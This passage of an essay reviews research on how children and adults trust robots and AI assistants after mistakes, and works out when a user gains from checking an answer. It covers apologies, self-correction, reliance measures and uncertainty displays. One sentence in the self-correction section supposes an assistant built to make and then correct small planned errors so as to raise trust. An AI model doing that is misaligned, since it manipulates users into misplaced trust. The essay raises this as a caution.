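An experiment by Rebecca Stower, Arvid Kappas and Kristyn Sommer seems to point the other way. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) describes how 111 children aged 3 to 6 watched videos of a robot and a human giving conflicting names for new objects. If only one had been reliable before, the children preferred that one. If both had been reliable, the children, especially the younger ones, tended to choose the robot.

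But when both informants had been reliable, the children had no error to forgive, and a slight preference could have decided their choice. Li and Yow gave each child only one informant, so a similar preference might not have shown up in their results. The children in the videos may also have been drawn to the robot because it was new to them.

Findings on 3-year-olds still conflict. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found that 3-year-olds hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human, while 5-year-olds went with whichever had been accurate. The findings may conflict because the robots differed. Those in the 2026 studies communicated without words and showed few signs of having a mind, whereas the robot in the videos named objects aloud.

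Children's beliefs about a machine affect how far they trust it. Geng and colleagues asked each child whether the informant had a will of its own, and the answers helped explain differences in trust in voice assistants and in people. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed 6- to 9-year-olds robots that differed only in colour and described each robot differently. For factual questions, the children preferred a robot that could supposedly think and remember to one that could supposedly feel happy or sad. Results from a single robot may therefore not carry over to other machines, let alone to an AI assistant that holds a fluent conversation.

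Adults may be more lenient than children towards inaccurate machines, so the difference between 3- and 5-year-olds doesn't necessarily mean that people get steadily better at judging machines by their accuracy. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a human or a robot partner, and the children were more sceptical of an inaccurate robot. Adults might know that machines often fail and then work again, or they might be too forgiving. Comparing the two age groups can't show which, because the comparison has no benchmark for how much trust the robot deserved.

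### When bad advice becomes good again

An AI's accuracy can fall and then recover, for instance when its search tool breaks and the company fixes it. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, imitated this with 131 people who sorted 216 images into two categories, either abstract shapes of two types or real and fake pictures. Participants first did the task alone, then repeated it in a later session with advice from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy was about 90% for the first 72 images, dropped to 75%, then 60%, then 45% over the next 72, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

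Participants' performance followed the quality of the advice. On their own they got roughly 68% of the images right. With good advice they got about 84%, which fell to about 75% when the advice worsened and returned to 84% when it improved. (The paper reports a statistical measure of sensitivity. These percentages convert it for someone with no leaning toward either category.)

The recovery in performance doesn't mean that participants regained trust. Someone who followed the advice equally often throughout would also have done worse in the middle and equally well at the two ends, because only the quality of the advice changed. They would have kept doing badly if the AI had never improved.

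The published paper doesn't settle whether participants' reported trust rose or fell after the advice got worse. According to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell, but according to the results, discussion and conclusion, trust fell, distrust rose, and neither returned to its earlier level. The signs of the coefficients in the regression tables fit the abstract, while the researchers' interpretation fits the other sections. If trust rose, participants trusted the AI more as it became less accurate than a coin toss. If trust fell and stayed down while they went on using the advice, they resemble the people who kept using a robot they trusted less than before.

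Participants' ratings did not change substantially when accuracy first dropped from 90% to 75%. Over those 24 images, a participant who recognised every error would have seen about six, instead of the two or three expected at 90%. But the researchers mention feedback only for the practice rounds, and they did not test whether participants could tell good advice from bad. Someone who found the images difficult would have been unable to tell whether much of the advice was right.

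Peters and Scharlau also told half of the participants to use the AI's advice but to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. Overall, the warned group did no better than the other half. They gained slightly less from correct advice, and any extra protection against wrong advice was too small to establish. This makes sense, because a general warning can make people doubt all the advice a little more, but it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

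### Apologies and explanations

An apology after an error may make the user feel better disposed toward an assistant, but it is a reason to trust the next answer only if a good assistant would apologise more often than a bad one. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) points out that chatbots apologise very readily. If good and bad assistants both apologise whenever a user objects, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a user who gave an assistant a 31% chance of being good before the apology should still give it 31% afterward.

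A person's apology can be better evidence than an AI assistant's that a mistake won't be repeated. The philosopher Nick Smith, whose account Ashktorab and colleagues use, lists twelve features of a full apology, including a commitment to reform. A clerk who is ashamed of giving out the wrong deadline may look up the next one. An assistant's apology in one conversation normally doesn't change the underlying model, so the next person who asks about the deadline may get the same wrong date.

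Children seem to judge an informant's goodwill separately from her reliability. In both of Ronfard and Lane's experiments, about half of the participants heard the woman say "I'm really sorry. I made a mistake" after each error. When she erred only once, children who heard the apology were more likely to think she had made an honest mistake, but they were no more likely to follow her in the next round. When she erred six times, the apologies did not change children's or adults' trust in her or their judgments of her intentions. People who heard six apologies judged her less smart than did people who heard none.

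Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between pairs of apologies from a chatbot. In the stories participants read, the chatbot had given a woman stereotyped career advice, invented a reference, or got a reservation time wrong. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error to ones that expressed sympathy or just said sorry, but they preferred sympathy for the stereotyped advice and had no clear preference for the invented reference. The chatbot fixed its error in every story, so these choices show which apologies people like to read, not whether an apology helped them judge later answers better.

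An assistant's explanation of its mistake can be evidence if it identifies the cause, because the user then knows better which other answers to doubt. But the explanation is itself an unchecked answer from a source whose reliability is in doubt. If the assistant says it took the deadline from last year's page, the user can open the page and check the year. An explanation such as "I misread your question" is much harder to check, and a bad assistant could give it as easily as a good one.

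Ronfard and Lane suggest testing this with children by comparing "I'm sorry I made a mistake" with "I'm sorry but I couldn't see the sticker". The second gives a cause, and a child can see whether that cause is still there in the next round.

### Self-correction and repair

Correcting an error takes more ability than apologising for it. In an experiment reported in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with "Drew", a sociable chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, either Drew itself, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in it about equally. On a seven-point scale, people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 if it had corrected itself and at 4.8 in both of the other groups. Ratings of its expertise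 differed by a similar amount.

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. The experiment found a difference between the groups, but Drew made an error in every group, and participants rated Drew only at the end. Self-correction may therefore have left Drew's credibility intact or repaired only part of the damage. The experiment also didn't test whether people were more willing to believe Drew's next claim.

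Suppose that good sources correct half of their own errors without prompting and bad sources correct a tenth. With the clerk's error rates, an error that the source corrects unprompted leaves a 69% chance that the source is good, while an uncorrected error reduces the chance to 20%. Participants were therefore reasonable to think better of a chatbot that corrected itself, if they took the correction as a sign of ability. But the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. A company could raise trust in the same way, without improving its assistant's answers, by having the assistant make small errors and correct them.

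People may also give self-correction too much credit. Sen and Lee cite earlier research in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none. With the clerk's error rates, that judgment would be justified only if good sources corrected at least 33 times as large a share of their errors as bad sources did. Otherwise, a plain correct answer is better evidence of a good source than an error followed by a correction.

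The same caution applies to an assistant that announces its mistakes. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant. People trusted the assistant more when it told them about its mistakes than when it didn't try to repair their trust, and telling them early tended to work better. Knowing which instruction was wrong helps someone who is building a car, but the extra trust was better calibrated only if the remaining instructions were good enough to justify it.

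The best reason for trust to return is that someone has removed the cause of the error. Sen and Lee describe research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures, but showing people that the robot had improved raised their trust above its original level. This can be reasonable, because an improved robot may be more reliable than it was before it failed.

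Users of AI assistants more often hear about a repair than see it demonstrated. Suppose a user gives an assistant a 31% chance of being good on voting questions, then reads that the company has connected it to an official database. The user thinks the connection is 60% likely to work, and that if it does, it will make the assistant good. That chance then rises to 72% before the user has checked any new answers. Checking two answers and finding them correct raises it to 88%.

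The 60% is the weakest estimate because the user may have only the company's announcement to base it on. If the company also published its assistant's results on the same few hundred voting questions before and after the change, users could replace that guess with evidence from far more answers than any of them would have time to check.

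## How one mistake should change what a user does

The earlier comparison of a three-minute check with a missed vote is one case of a general rule for deciding when to check. Suppose the assistant's next answer is correct with probability p, acting on a wrong answer would cost the user L, and a dependable check costs c. Acting without a check then costs (1 − p) × L on average, so checking pays when

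(1 − p) × L > c

If a wrong answer would cost $100 and a check takes $2 worth of effort, the user should check whenever trust is below 98%. For a user with a hundred answers' worth of evidence, one error might lower trust from 95% to 94%. This user should already have been checking, so the error doesn't change what they should do. A fall from 98.5% to 97% is only slightly larger, but it raises the average cost of acting without a check from $1.50 to $3, so the user should start checking.

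Even then, a user who ignored the mistake would lose only $1 per question on average, because the expected loss from not checking is $3 and a check costs $2. Someone close to the threshold therefore gains little from calculating their trust to the nearest percentage point.

### When to skip the assistant

The user can also do without the assistant when checking an answer takes the same steps as finding it. For example, the user would check a registration deadline by opening the election office's page, so a user who plans to check every such answer may as well go straight to the page.

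An assistant is more useful when answers are easier to check than to find. Suppose someone remembers the plot of a novel but not its title. Finding the title without help would take $20 worth of effort, while looking up a title the assistant suggests would take $1. If the suggestion is wrong, the person still has to do the full search, so asking and checking costs $1 + (1 − p) × $20 on average, where p is the chance that the suggestion is right. That is less than $20 whenever p is above 5%, so even an assistant that has just made several mistakes is worth asking.

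When a user can't check an answer, they have to weigh the risk of it being wrong against the harm of having no answer. A forager who can't find an expert should throw away a doubtful mushroom even if the assistant is right 99% of the time, because a 1% chance of poisoning is worse than losing a meal.

### Checks that miss errors

The formula assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If a check exposes only a share s of wrong answers, it is worth making when (1 − p) × s × L > c. With the same $100 loss and $2 cost, a check that exposes 60% of errors is worth making only when trust is below about 96.7%, so the user whose trust fell from 98.5% to 97% shouldn't make it.

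A poor check can also lead the user to reject a right answer. Suppose this happens with 5% of right answers and does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. The check is then worth doing only when trust is below about 89%, because a more reliable assistant gives so many right answers that false alarms outnumber the errors found.

People often check answers poorly. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three of them. Participants could also consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Those who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. This doesn't prove that a second AI is the better check, because participants chose when to look things up and may have searched the web mostly when a question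 confused them. Reference answers can also go out of date. The country with the most forest per person was Suriname during the experiment, but by late November it was Guyana.

A second AI can also mislead a user, since different models share some errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered quiz questions with advice from two AI systems. Teams that started with the right answer gave it up for wrong AI advice 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both systems agreed on the wrong answer.

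Feeling sure of an answer is a particularly weak check. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. Participants who knew more about the technology were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately.

People also don't seem to decide whether to check by weighing the risk of an error against the effort of checking. Yazan and colleagues found that some participants always checked and others never did, and that prior trust in chatbots mattered more than the properties of the answer. In a survey of 1,000 US users reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), only 39% gave high stakes as a reason for double-checking.

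### The user's next requests

The table applies the formula to four things the user might ask after catching the wrong registration deadline. The costs are invented. As in the earlier example, trust in the assistant's voting answers falls from 95% to 85%. If the correlation between subjects is 0.3 and the user is as unsure about the assistant's medical answers as about its voting answers, trust in the medical answers falls by three points. The user has seen the assistant edit many documents and is only a third as unsure about its editing, so trust in its editing falls by one point.

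| Request | Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Cost of checking | Check if trust is below | Trust before the mistake | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which documents to take to the polls | $100 | $1 | 99% | 95% | 85% |
| Whether the polling place has parking | $10 | $1 | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| The dose of a blood-pressure drug | $10,000 | $10 | 99.9% | 90% | 87% |
| Editing a job application letter | $20 | $1 | 95% | 97% | 96% |

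The mistake changes what the user should do only for the question about parking. The answer about which documents to bring needed checking even before the mistake, and the user can get it directly from the county's page. The same threshold applies to answers the user accepted before the mistake but hasn't yet acted on. If the assistant gave the polling place's address last week, the user should look that up too.

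The medical question needs a call to a pharmacist whether or not the assistant has ever been wrong about voting. At 90% trust, acting on the dose unchecked would already cost $1,000 on average, compared with $10 for the call. Reading the answer carefully is no substitute. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of the drug labetalol. The wrong version of the drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Across the three topics, people rated right answers 3.78 for accuracy on a five-point scale and wrong ones 3.63. (If a medical question has little at stake, such as how long a bruise takes to fade, the user can accept the answer unchecked.)

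Someone who reads the edited letter before sending it will notice most clumsy changes without a separate check. The $1 check in the table is a line-by-line comparison with the original, which would also reveal a changed date or job title. At 96% trust, the user can skip it. But if the user asks the assistant to edit a leaflet telling neighbours how to register to vote, the assistant might wrongly change the deadline. That date falls under voting questions, and a mistake could keep several people from voting.

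### Which test to try next

The user could also test the assistant before relying on it again, but a test is worthwhile only if some result would change what the user does. No realistic number of test questions would raise trust to the 99% needed to skip checking the identity documents.

For the question about parking, tests could change the decision but would save very little. In the graded model, the user had eight or nine answers' worth of evidence before the mistake, so five correct answers would bring trust back from 85% to 90%. At 90%, acting on an unchecked answer costs as much on average as checking it, so the user saves nothing. After 19 correct answers in total, trust would be back at 95% and the user would save an average of 50 cents per question. The tests would be worth the effort only for someone who asks many such questions.

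The best follow-up is usually to ask the assistant for its source and open it. This checks an answer the user needs and gives them another confirmed result to judge the assistant by. It may also show why the assistant went wrong, and so which of its other answers to doubt. If the cited page doesn't exist, as some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had found, the user has reason to doubt the assistant's answers on other subjects too. But a real page may be the one that misled the assistant, so the user should check its date and publisher, or go to the official page instead.

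A question with a known answer is cheaper, since the user doesn't have to look anything up. It is informative only if a poor assistant would be likely to get it wrong. After an outdated deadline, a good choice is something in the same subject that changed recently, such as a polling place that has moved. Suppose the user thinks it 50% likely that the assistant often relies on old pages. If it does, it will give the old address 60% of the time, and if it doesn't, 5% of the time. The old address raises the user's suspicion to 92%, and the new one lowers it to 30%. (Asking for the deadline again mainly shows whether that particular error recurs.)

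Testing the assistant on a different subject makes sense if the user is about to rely on it there. If the user's trust and uncertainty are the same for voting and spreadsheets, and the correlation between the two subjects is 0.3, an answer about voting moves trust about spreadsheets only 0.3 times as far as an answer about spreadsheets would. It reduces the expected squared error of that trust by only 0.3², or 9%, as much. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet should therefore try the formula on a few rows with known totals instead of asking about polling places.

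### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* is acting on wrong answers, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones. Average trust can't reveal either. Suppose an assistant gets 80 answers out of 100 right. One user fully trusts those 80 and fully distrusts the other 20. Another fully trusts 80 answers picked at random and fully distrusts the rest. Both have average trust of 80%, which matches the assistant's reliability, but the second accepts about 16 wrong answers and rejects about 16 right ones.

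*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures under-reliance and over-reliance separately. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *Relative AI reliance* is how often participants switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's is right, so a low figure indicates under-reliance. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong, so a low figure indicates over-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether the advice had any influence.

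In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake after seeing an AI's verdict. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right half the time.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Trust rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 4.45 |
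| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 4.40 |

Trust was almost the same in both groups, although the group with highlighting followed good advice more often. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting didn't merely make people follow the AI more, since relative self-reliance hardly fell. But the results are also compatible with relative self-reliance falling by about nine points, as much as relative AI reliance rose. Without highlighting, participants could barely tell good advice from bad, switching to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong.

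How much people say they rely on an AI only roughly predicts how much they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice.

These measures score each decision by its outcome, so they can make a sensible policy look bad. Someone who knows nothing about a subject, can't check the answers and has an assistant that is right 95% of the time should usually accept every answer. That person would score 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people's results with the best possible from combining their own predictions with the AI's recommendations. By that standard, accepting every answer isn't a fault if the user has no information to help identify the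 wrong ones.

A researcher could use the two measures to study how people respond to a single mistake. If they simply followed the assistant less afterward, relative AI reliance would fall and relative self-reliance would rise. If the mistake taught them which answers to doubt, relative self-reliance would rise with little or no fall in relative AI reliance.

### What users can tell from an answer

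A language model's internal confidence is often a better guide to whether its answer is right than its users' confidence is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The models' confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. The readers' confidence was higher for the right answer about 59% to 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance (50%).

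Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. They would probably overestimate less on ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of those right. The models are also old now. The readers' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because a newer model's mistakes may be even harder to spot.

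Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A friendly manner may have a similar effect. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm.

In a second experiment, the models' explanations opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't answer the questions more accurately. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and they couldn't look one up. A user who can open the county's page could respond to the same warning by checking the answer there.

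### Displays of uncertainty and track records

Many researchers have tried showing users how confident an AI is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web. Some saw no information about the model's uncertainty, while others saw it for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

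| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people clearly more accurate. The word-by-word display increased agreement with the model overall, and the step-by-step display reduced checking. People who saw the step-by-step display searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty display, and they opened fewer links. They may have felt that the checking had already been done for them, which is how one person interviewed by Warren and colleagues interpreted high confidence.

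A model's confidence can also be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Displaying their confidence would therefore mislead users most on hard questions.

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, displays of confidence and sources had small effects on people's trust, and those effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, trust fell by 1.42 points on a five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 points if it was right. Bayes' rule would produce roughly these changes in people who had given the answer a 76% chance of being right.

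A record of the assistant's accuracy in each subject would give users evidence that most of these displays lack. For example, an assistant could state that it had correctly answered 67 of the last 100 test questions about voting. Like any published test, this would give the user a firm starting point, so one wrong deadline would hardly change their trust. From the record, the user would know to check voting answers in general, but not which of them were wrong. Experimenters could test the record's effect by showing some participants the record for each subject and others only an overall average, then measuring both kinds of reliance and how often participants checked answers.

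### Warnings, explanations and sources

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice that was often wrong. One group saw a reminder to verify the information, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table shows the results for logic questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

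| Aid | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people reject wrong advice. They also seemed to reject more right advice, though that difference could be due to chance. If the averages are accurate, whether highlighting is worthwhile depends on how reliable the assistant is. If the assistant is right in 90 of 100 disagreements with a user, highlighting would make the user reject about 13 more right answers and about two more wrong ones. It would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

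The reminder improved the balance between the two errors on the logic questions but not on the jars. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons, so the one success may be luck. They also asked participants not to consult other sources, so the reminder could make people think again but not look anything up. A permanent reminder may lose its effect as users get used to it. The aids also had drawbacks. Leaving out the final answer made people spend much longer on the advice, and people who saw any of the three aids rated the advice as less helpful.

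Giving users more specific prompts may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether an AI's plans and drafts contained errors, and those prompted to examine the AI's assumptions were the most accurate.

Explanations mostly make people follow an AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with them (37.7%) than without (40.0%). Sources seem to be better at helping users catch errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that sources help users reject wrong answers, though they can also make users less willing to ask follow-up questions.

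Sources also reduce the cost of checking. Suppose a link opens the election office's page at the sentence that gives the deadline, so a check costs 50 cents instead of $2. If a wrong answer would cost $100, the threshold rises from 98% to 99.5%. Checking then becomes worthwhile even for a user who trusts the assistant at 99% and has never caught it in a mistake.
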